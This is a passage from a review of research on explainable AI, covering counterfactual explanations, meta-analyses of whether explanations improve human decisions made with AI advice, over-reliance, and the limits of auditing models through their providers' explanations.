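A single counterfactual shows one place where the decision changes. From the sentence about 41,000 euros, the applicant can predict the bank's answer for people with the same debt and time in the job, as long as a higher income never turns a yes into a no. She can't use it to predict the answer for a neighbour with an income of 36,000 euros, a debt of 5,000 euros and 2 years in the job.

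A second counterfactual could help the applicant predict the neighbour's result, if she also learns that cutting her debt by about 7,300 euros would have been enough on its own. The neighbour earns 6,000 euros more than she does, which is 55% of the rise in income she needed, and owes 5,000 euros less, which is 68% of the cut in debt. These add up to more than 100%, so she can predict that the bank will approve the neighbour's loan, and the neighbour does score 65. This works because the bank's model adds up points. If the effect of debt depended on income, the calculation could fail for people unlike the applicant.

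Experiments also suggest that more examples help. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a study by Bove and colleagues in which people understood a loan model better after seeing several counterfactuals than after one. But even many examples may teach only part of the rule. Participants in the drink-driving experiment practised on 40 cases and improved by less than five percentage points. Warren and colleagues also describe an experiment with a simulated insulin adviser, in which explanations that contrasted two outcomes helped people identify the decisive feature but did not help them predict the adviser's output.

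People are therefore most likely to learn a model's rule from counterfactuals when they see many of them, when the model has few features and their effects are regular, and when they can test their ideas and get feedback. With one counterfactual, or a complex model, they mainly learn about the individual case. That can be enough for an applicant who wants to know what would get her the loan, but not for a loan officer who has to anticipate the model's mistakes on the next application.

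## Whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice

A loan officer who sees a model's recommendation has to decide whether to follow it, and an explanation might help her notice when the model has made a mistake. But if a bank gives its officers recommendations with SHAP charts and their decisions improve, the charts may have contributed nothing. The recommendations alone would help any officer who is less accurate than the model. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who get both advice and an explanation with people who get the same advice alone.

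### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. In all of them, people chose from a fixed set of answers, and Haag compared the share they got right. The analysis left out experiments in which people predicted a model's output. It also left out those in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice could carry over from one condition to the other.

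The tasks varied in difficulty, so Haag converted each result to a *standardised mean difference*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.52 would be about 8 points, and one of 0.09 would be just over 1 point.

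| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation, against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with an explanation, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only experiments at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only experiments at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, only feature importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
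| The same, only similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, only counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

People who got AI advice with an explanation did much better than people who got no advice, but most of that gain came from the advice itself. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations means the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of the people who had only the advice.

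Even 0.09 may be too high, because the experiments that Haag rated at greater risk of bias reported larger benefits. The risk rises, for example, when researchers do not describe how they assigned people to groups, or when they exclude participants afterwards. Without the high-risk experiments, the average fell to 0.07, and the interval included zero.

The results do not show that feature importance works better than counterfactuals. Only feature importance had a clearly positive average, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, and the interval for counterfactuals is wide enough to include 0.11. Haag also counted anchor explanations as counterfactuals, although anchors describe conditions under which the output stays the same rather than changes that would alter it.

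Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had earlier found much the same with less data in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. From nine articles, they estimated that adding explanations to AI advice had an average effect of 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, so the small average is compatible with large benefits in some settings and harm in others. Haag's larger collection suggests such settings are uncommon. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between its experiments, and removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10.

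In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone set a higher standard, asking whether a person working with an AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Researchers call this complementary performance or synergy. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), which re-analysed the same 74 studies, reports that the combination did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combinations achieved synergy where people alone were more accurate than the AI. Explanations made no overall difference.

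### How explanations can increase over-reliance

An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate without helping them recognise the AI's mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes/no loan cases, and an officer accepts 75% of its recommendations, regardless of whether they are right. She accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 5 of the wrong ones, so she makes 65 correct decisions. The bank then adds a chart that makes the advice look more convincing, and she accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong recommendations. She now accepts 72 of the right ones and rejects only 2 of the wrong ones, so she makes 74 correct decisions, 9 more than before, even though she catches fewer of the model's errors. If the model had been right in only 40 of the 100 cases, the same chart would have lowered her number of correct decisions from 45 to 42.

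In some experiments where explanations improved people's decisions, the gains may have come from trusting the AI blindly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviewed a group of these experiments. In them, the AI was much more accurate than the people, and people with explanations never did better than the AI alone.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. They did better with the AI's advice and confidence score than they or the AI did alone. Adding explanations gave them no further advantage, as Fok and Weld report. The explanations also made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

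Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied what happens when a medical AI is systematically biased. According to The Hospitalist, a newspaper for hospital doctors, clinicians from 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers showed 226 clinicians AI predictions with heatmaps and 231 the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models they had deliberately biased.

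*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians in a study by Jabbour and colleagues were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Seeing a standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the predictions came with heatmaps. A biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the study found that heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. Heatmaps would therefore have done little to protect a hospital's patients from a biased model. However, the clinicians were responding to written cases in a survey and might have been more careful with real patients.

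### Whether people read the explanations

People who barely look at a heatmap or chart cannot use it to spot an AI's error. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this almost by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. One group saw no explanations, while the others saw feature importance as coloured highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or a text.

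In one round, the researchers hid an instruction in an explanation that told participants to choose the answer the AI had rejected. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Participants were about as accurate overall as people who had done the task under supervision, so they weren't simply clicking through the study. But in each of these tests the AI had agreed with the participant's first answer, which gave them little reason to read on. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them.

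Reading explanations only after disagreeing with the model saves time, but it doesn't help when the user and the model make the same mistake. If a loan officer wants to approve a bad loan and the model recommends approving it, she will probably not study the explanation that might have changed her mind.

When the AI disagreed with people's first answers, they were somewhat better at following its correct advice, but the difference depended on the explanation and their experience with AI.

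| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience to switch about three quarters of the time, almost regardless of whether the AI was right. People also spent longest on text, so more time with an explanation did not necessarily mean better judgement. Spillner and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and some of the groups are small. Overall, people improved from 65.5% correct to 72.3%, but they could have done equally well by accepting every AI suggestion.

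### Experiments in which explanations helped

People may also skip an explanation because checking it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Without an explanation, a person can check an AI's answer to a difficult maze only by solving the maze. When the explanation highlights a path, the person can trace it and see whether it runs into a wall. These explanations reduced over-reliance. The result suggests that many people will check advice when doing so takes little effort, and that those who follow wrong advice are not always careless or overawed by the AI.

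Counterfactuals may also help people reject wrong advice. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI for Human-AI Collaborative Clinical Decision Making*, asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to assess how well stroke survivors could move. Both groups relied too much on wrong AI advice, but their over-reliance was 21% lower with counterfactuals than with explanations that highlighted important features. Perhaps reading how the movement would have to differ made people look at the patient again. The study was small. The 21% also compares two kinds of explanation, so it does not show that counterfactuals are better than advice alone.

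In a larger experiment, reported in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's advice, its confidence and its general accuracy. Four other groups got the same information plus one each of SHAP scores, DiCE counterfactuals, similar cases or rules. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores, but the counterfactual group appeared to make more accurate decisions. The gain was larger when the AI was wrong.

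Cau and Spano's evidence only weakly supports their conclusion that counterfactuals improved accuracy. The result had a p-value of 0.015, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1.5% of the time. That missed the 1% limit they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The result also compared counterfactuals with no AI at all, so the gain includes any benefit of the advice itself. When they compared the groups with one another, they found no significant differences in accuracy, including between counterfactuals and advice alone.

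The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation. People followed the AI much more often when its confidence was high, even though the researchers had chosen cases in which high confidence did not guarantee a correct answer. Averaged over the eight applications, people given AI advice agreed with it about 77% of the time when it was wrong and 69% when it was right. Some would have made the same mistakes alone, so not all of this agreement is over-reliance in the stricter sense.

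The effect of an explanation may also depend on the person using it. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), Cau and Spano combined some of the loan data with data from a similar experiment on job applications. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, feature-importance explanations led to less over-reliance than explanations of the model's general rules among people who said they did not enjoy effortful thinking, but more among people who said they did. This surprising result is based on only 133 decisions and needs confirmation.

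### Checking the answer instead of the model

Fok and Weld propose a general reason for these mixed results, which is that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. The highlighted path through a maze does this, as does a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that contains the answer to a factual question. They compare such tasks to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

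By their argument, faithfulness, the main concern of the earlier sections, is largely irrelevant to decisions of this kind. A path that leads to the exit proves that the maze has a solution, even if the AI reached its answer in some other way. An explanation can also describe the model perfectly without helping the decision-maker judge the case. An officer who learns that an applicant's debt took 6 points off the score, or that an income of 41,000 euros would have led to approval, knows something about the bank's model, but not whether the applicant will repay.

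Feature-importance and counterfactual explanations can still expose an obvious mistake, such as a debt entered with an extra zero or a model that penalises higher incomes. But Fok and Weld warn that people often find excuses for a reason that looks odd, and become overconfident when a reason matches their expectations.

They tested their theory on 29 results from published experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people with explained advice outperformed both the AI and people working alone. The other 24 explanations did not allow verification. In 21 of these, people with explained advice did not outperform both. In the other three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, they did, but so did people who had only the AI's advice and confidence.

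The classification fits every result, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. Researchers who already know the results may classify an explanation as verifiable because it helped. The five successes also had something else in common, which is that none used feature scores or counterfactuals of the kind a bank might give its officers. Four used written reasons for an answer, and the fifth used the highlighted mazes.

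The theory does fit results outside the five. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar plates than when shown a list of ingredients. The plates may have given them something to compare with the meal in front of them. Fok and Weld regard verification as a matter of degree, so a partial check like this could still help somewhat.

A partial check can also be conclusive in only one direction. A highlighted path that reaches the exit proves that a maze has a solution, but if the path hits a wall, the maze may still have one. Similarly, an officer who spots a wrong debt figure has a reason to doubt the recommendation, but she still has to work out the right decision.

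### The medical case for post hoc explanations

Some critics oppose post hoc explanations in medicine because these explanations only approximate the model's reasoning. One group has called the understanding they provide "fool's gold". Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing how a decision was made. They point out that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and that other people still rely on those reasons.

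They argue that post hoc explanations can help doctors predict how a model will respond to changes, diagnose patients more accurately, and justify their decisions. The experiments on predicting models give the first claim some support, mainly for simple models. For the claim about accuracy, they cite *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024). Radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's predictions came with heatmaps. The heatmaps also made them more likely to accept the AI's correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones, so blind trust cannot explain the improvement.

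Other medical results are less favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The 0.8-point gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps added 1.5 points to the benefit of a standard model but did not prevent the harm from biased models.

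*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but participants saw only correct advice. Anything that made them agree with the advice more often would have raised their accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would have helped them reject incorrect advice.

Verification might explain why the radiologists benefited. A heatmap that points to a possible lesion tells a radiologist where to look, and she can judge the spot herself. Heart failure is harder to confirm from one part of an image because the diagnosis also depends on the patient's symptoms and history. But this account does not obviously explain why heatmaps did so little for the neurosurgeons. Fok and Weld had classed image heatmaps as explanations that do not allow verification. If that classification is right, the radiology result counts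 against their theory. If the heatmaps did allow verification, then whether an explanation is verifiable depends on the task as well as the method, and researchers will have to judge it case by case.

The claim about justification is harder to test. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining explanations of individual outputs with information about how a system was built, how reliable it is, and where it is known to fail. This seems sensible, because a heatmap highlighting a plausible part of the lung could support a wrong diagnosis as easily as a right one. A record of the system's errors would give a doctor better grounds for deciding how much to trust it.

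They also propose ways to reduce over-reliance, such as making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Spillner and colleagues had participants record their judgement first, but they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about a third of the cases where the AI misled them. The longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it. Recording a judgement first may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them less willing to change their minds, which would also lead them to reject good advice.

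Hatherley and colleagues claim only that post hoc explanations help under some conditions and are not a complete solution. The radiology result supports this claim, but it does not mean that a hospital can expect to benefit from adding heatmaps to whatever system it uses.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Besides using explanations to verify each answer, a person who sees many cases and their outcomes might learn what the explanations tend to look like when the AI is wrong. For instance, an officer might notice that the model often fails when time in the job has the largest score.

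Most experiments give people little chance to learn from feedback. Of the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, only 10 told some or all participants the correct answer after each case. Berger and colleagues compared these 10 with the rest, measuring how well people with AI performed relative to the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In studies that gave explanations without feedback, people with AI did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). In studies that gave both, they did better by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback mattered.

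Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. The pattern is promising, but no study in the collection varied feedback experimentally. The few studies that provided feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more motivated participants.

Feedback is also easier to arrange in a laboratory than at work. A doctor may get a test result within days that shows whether the AI's diagnosis was right, but a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. She will never learn whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

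## What explanations give an auditor

An auditor has to reach a conclusion about a whole model, such as whether it uses an applicant's sex. Explanations could save a lot of testing, but only if the auditor can believe them. The provider, which is the organisation that runs the model, usually produces the explanations and may have something to hide.

### With an honest provider

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, worked out how many questions an auditor needs to ask to learn whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that changing this feature alone sometimes changes the model's decision. The provider keeps the model secret but answers truthfully. The auditor submits invented applicants, and for each one the provider returns the model's decision and an explanation of an agreed kind.

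Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. A single pair with different decisions proves that the model uses sex. If a share ε of all possible pairs would get different decisions, the chance that n random pairs all miss the problem is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to δ, the auditor needs about

n = (1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

pairs. If sex changes the decision in 1% of pairs and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing this, ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05, and n is about 300. The method works for any model, but rare effects are expensive to find. If sex mattered in one pair in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 pairs.

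An auditor needs to ask only one question if the model is linear and the counterfactual explanation is truthful. In the loan formula, the applicants who score exactly 60 points lie on a flat surface that separates approvals from refusals. The shortest route from the refused applicant to that surface meets it at a right angle, because any sideways movement would add distance without adding points. Along this route, each feature changes in proportion to its weight. If a thousand euros and a year count as equally large changes, the closest counterfactual raises her income by 1.52 thousand euros, lowers her debt by 2.28 thousand euros and adds 3.03 years in the job. These changes are in the ratio 2 : −3 : 4, the same as the weights in the formula.

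A feature with a weight of zero would not change, and every other feature would change at least a little. The auditor can therefore ask for one counterfactual and check whether sex has changed. Measuring the features in different units would alter the proportions of the changes, but not which features change.

The proof requires the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance, chosen from all possible values. Banks have good reasons to use other kinds of counterfactual. The closest counterfactual at bank A by the MAD formula, which adds up the scaled changes, raised only the applicant's income. An auditor who applied the one-question test to it would wrongly conclude that the bank ignores debt.

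Restricting the search to realistic values can also hide a feature's influence. Suppose the bank gives men an extra half point and codes women as 0 and men as 1. The closest counterfactual would set the refused applicant's sex to 0.38, which is useless as advice but proves that sex has a weight. If the search allows only 0 or 1, changing her sex adds more distance than it removes from the other changes, so the closest counterfactual doesn't change it.

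The test also fails when the boundary between approval and refusal is curved, because one counterfactual shows the boundary's direction at only one point, and sex might affect the decision only at other points.

Other explanations save less work. An anchor gives ranges of input values within which the model's output stays the same. In the worst case, an auditor of a linear model learns nothing from anchors beyond the decisions themselves. For example, if a model refuses everyone below a certain income, an anchor for a refused applicant might cover only people who earn less than she does, and the auditor could have guessed that they would be refused too. Typical anchors were more useful in an experiment with census data on income, where Yadav and colleagues needed fewer than half as many questions to learn a linear model with anchors as without them.

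They also tested decision trees, where the explanation was the chain of yes/no tests the model applied to the case. The auditor reads the chain, changes a value to send the next case down a different branch, and stops on reaching a test of the feature in question.

| Data and feature | Tests and endpoints in the tree | Average questions with explanations | Average questions with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
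| Income, sex | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, sex | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest type, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All these trees used the feature, so the averages measure how quickly an auditor can detect its use. Confirming that a tree does not use the feature takes longer, because the auditor has to explore the whole tree.

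### Faults that nobody suspects

The auditor in *XAudit* has already decided which feature to test, but many faults come from a feature nobody thought of, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. If most of the tagged X-rays in the training data come from one kind of patient, a model may learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Such a feature is called spurious because it isn't a valid basis for the model's prediction.

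Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with known faults of this kind, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To make a faulty model, they added a signal (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only. They called a model faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and sound if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

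They then compared heatmaps from four methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. They scored similarity on a scale where identical images get 1, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

On tagged images, the faulty hand X-ray model's heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. An inspector who already suspected the tag could therefore partly confirm the suspicion. But the heatmaps of sound models also highlighted tags. On dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one, which did not rely on the tag. An inspector who relied on these heatmaps might reject a good model. For the blurred background, no method worked reliably, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

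An inspector who does not suspect that the model relies on the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty model's heatmaps with the sound model's on untagged hand X-rays. The similarity score was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth, guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. On their own scale, however, the three lower scores indicate only weak similarity, so those heatmaps did differ between the models. The difference would be hard to use, since an inspector normally has no sound model for comparison and an untagged image has no tag to highlight.

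The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The experiment tested heatmaps, concept scores (which measure how strongly an output depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes), and lists of the training images that had most influenced an output. The table gives the median ratings.

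| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw explanations but received no warning were less enthusiastic about the faulty model than people who saw only its predictions, but they did not reject it. Among people who were warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. Concept scores suit an inspector who has been warned particularly well, because someone has to name the suspicious concept before the method can test it.

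These results seem to conflict with those of Colin and colleagues, whose participants learned from heatmaps that a husky classifier relied on the background. But every photograph has a background, so they could see the misused feature each time, whereas a tag that appears in a few images is easier to miss.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works across different types of explanation, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some post hoc explanations may be effective for finding unknown spurious features. The disagreement matters less once an auditor suspects a particular feature, because she can then add or remove it and run the model again.

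### Judging discrimination

Discrimination is a fault auditors do expect, so explanations should have a better chance of exposing it. *Explaining Models* (2019) reports an early experiment on how explanations affect people's judgements of a model's fairness.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports that comparisons with similar cases helped people see that the model had treated particular cases differently. Descriptions of each feature's influence made people more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to think it fair. A provider that is allowed to choose the style of explanation therefore has some control over how fair its model appears.

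*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) examined what people do with such impressions. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with advice from one of two AI models. The models gave identical advice, including mistakes that followed stereotypes, such as labelling women who were professors as teachers. One model relied on gendered words and the other on words relevant to the job, and LIME highlighted the most important words for participants. Another group received the advice without explanations.

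In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga found that people who saw gendered words highlighted thought the model was less fair. They overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw highlighted words that looked relevant. But the extra overrides were no more accurate. Participants labeled more women as professors whether or not they were. People who saw relevant-looking words followed the stereotyped advice more often, including when it was wrong.

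The gap between the error rates for men and women narrowed when the explanations highlighted gendered words and widened when they highlighted relevant ones, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that the explanations changed which errors occurred without helping anyone find them. An auditor who read the same highlights would have called one model biased and the other acceptable, although the two models made identical decisions.

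A model can also discriminate through a proxy, which is a permitted feature closely related to a protected one. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 350 people, who judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The researchers added an invented gender for each applicant to real loan records and linked it to repayment so that the trained model would be biased against women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender. Others saw a university instead, and the model penalised applicants from women's colleges.

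Each participant judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay, so its approval rate for women was 67% of its rate for men. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 80% is evidence of unfair impact.

Participants recognised the unfairness more often with a chart than without one when the chart showed gender counting against women, but not when it showed a women's college counting against an applicant. In both cases, people who saw charts approved fewer women than people who saw only the advice, so the charts made decisions less equal even when participants noticed the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an explanation can help people rationalise an unfair prediction. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which people who had seen explanations kept making less fair decisions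 after the explanations and the AI's predictions were removed.

The charts also made people's decisions more accurate, but this is weak evidence in the charts' favour. The researchers had built the link between gender and late payment into the data, so people who followed the biased model were bound to look accurate.

Participants then received extra information and judged ten more applicants. Some learned only that the model had failed the 80% test, while others also learned which universities were women's colleges. Among people without charts, learning both facts made the proxy bias easier to recognise but did not make decisions significantly fairer. Among people with charts, the extra information improved both recognition of the proxy bias and the approval rate for women, because it explained what the bars labelled with college names stood for.

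The most recent experiment, in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), showed people the AI's ethnic bias instead of feature scores. In it, 48 non-experts made parole decisions without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a display of the bias. The researchers used each criminal record for a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, so that the records themselves would not favour any group.

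Decisions made with the bias display were significantly fairer by sex and ethnicity than decisions made without AI. Much of this improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had deliberately balanced. The display improved fairness only marginally compared with recommendations alone. The bias figures were random numbers rather than measurements, so the experiment tested how people respond to a warning, not whether they can discover bias. Goyal and colleagues' study is more relevant to an auditor because its participants needed measured outcomes and facts about the proxy before the charts helped them.

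### When the provider may be lying

The explanations so far have all described the model that made the decisions, but nothing forces a provider to explain that model. Yadav and colleagues point out that if the provider answers all of the auditor's questions from a cleaner model, the auditor can't tell from the answers alone.

A provider might instead give true decisions and false explanations, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of the decisions. The auditor can then test a counterfactual by submitting it and seeing whether the decision changes. To test whether it is the closest counterfactual, she can submit random applicants who are closer to the original case. If any of them gets a different decision from the original, the provider's counterfactual was not the closest. But failing to find one does not prove that none exists, and for some kinds of model a complete check is extremely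 hard to compute.

Checking an anchor can take more work than testing without it. By the standard formula, an auditor needs about 18,000 cases to measure how often an anchor holds to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. To find a feature that matters in 1% of pairs, the auditor would need about 300 of the random pairs described at the start of this section. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without explanations when a provider is likely to lie.

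Many auditors cannot submit test cases. A group of refused applicants, or a charity that collects their letters, sees only the decisions and explanations that real people received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what such auditors could verify.

Suppose the bank explains a refusal with this anchor: "We refuse everyone with an income of 28,000 to 32,000 euros, a debt of 9,000 to 12,000 and 1 to 3 years in the job." The group can look through its letters for other people within these ranges. If the bank approved one of them, the explanation is wrong. If the group has no letters from such people, it can't use the letters to check the explanation.

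Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a region around the case plus a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. For an anchor, the rule is that the decision stays the same. LIME and gradient methods imply a linear rule that holds near the case, even if they do not state how far it extends. The auditor tries to estimate how many of the provider's explanations have a rule that disagrees with the model too often within its region.

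The number of known cases this requires is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region, so if that share is ten times smaller, the auditor needs about ten times as many cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that with too few cases, any method the auditor uses will give an inaccurate estimate at least one time in three for some model and set of explanations. They also proved that when the regions are reasonably large, the auditor can get an accurate estimate by splitting the cases into two halves and using one to check the explanations given for the other.

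Regions shrink quickly as the number of features grows. If an explanation gives a range for every feature, each range covers half of all applicants, and the features are unrelated, then with three features one applicant in eight falls inside the region. With ten features it is one in 1,024. With twenty it is about one in a million, so a group with 10,000 letters would probably have none from inside the region.

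A provider might respond by making its regions larger, but then a simple rule may no longer fit the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with data spread over three spheres, one inside another. The model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. For any linear explanation that applies within a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is one case in nine with three features and less than one in a billion with twenty.

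The impossibility result describes a worst case and assumes the auditor cannot choose which cases to examine. An auditor who can submit invented applicants can place as many as she likes inside a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also think anchors can be checkable for tables with few features. Heatmaps for images are harder to check, because each is so specific to one picture that hardly any other natural image would fall within its region.

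This framework does not cover SHAP, because a SHAP score comes with no region and no rule for nearby cases, but SHAP explanations are no easier to trust. If the bank publishes its scores and its average, the refused applicant can check that her −20, −6 and −12 add up to the gap between 38 and 76. But a bank that wanted to draw attention away from one feature could divide the same −38 differently among the features without changing the total.

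An explanation that passes these tests may still mislead in other ways, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard their check as a minimum. They conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a complex model's explanations are genuine without more access to the model. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that post hoc explanations cannot certify that a model is fair, partly because a provider can build a discriminatory model whose explanations show no sign of discrimination.

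### Choosing a convenient counterfactual

A provider with several true explanations to choose from can mislead people without inventing anything. Hinns and colleagues imagine a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan and tells her she would have got it if she had earned 10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, waits two years and gets the loan. Bob did not tell her that she would also have got it the first time if she had been a man, with no other change. He had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own standard he should have given her that one.

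A single refusal usually has many valid counterfactuals, so Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a stated procedure, which consists of the model, the search method and a rule for ranking the results. An explanation is cherry-picked if the procedure could have produced one that ranks higher. They then used census data on income and the DiCE search method to examine what an auditor could detect at three levels of access.

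At the highest level of access, the auditor gets the model, the code, the ranking rule and the random seeds, which fix the program's random choices. Bob claims to run DiCE with ten different seeds for each person and report the closest result, but he actually avoids any counterfactual that changes sex, marital status or relationship. The auditor catches him by rerunning the procedure and finding closer counterfactuals than some of those he reported.

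Bob is harder to catch if he claims to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes. Many counterfactuals change the same number of features, so he can usually find one that leaves sex unchanged and still has the fewest changes. The auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in 100. An auditor who checked ten of those 100 at random would have found none about 42% of the time.

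Even with this level of access, the auditor sees only what Bob chooses to disclose. If he tried several ranking rules and then declared only the one that favoured his preferred explanation, the auditor could reproduce his result and still not know about the others.

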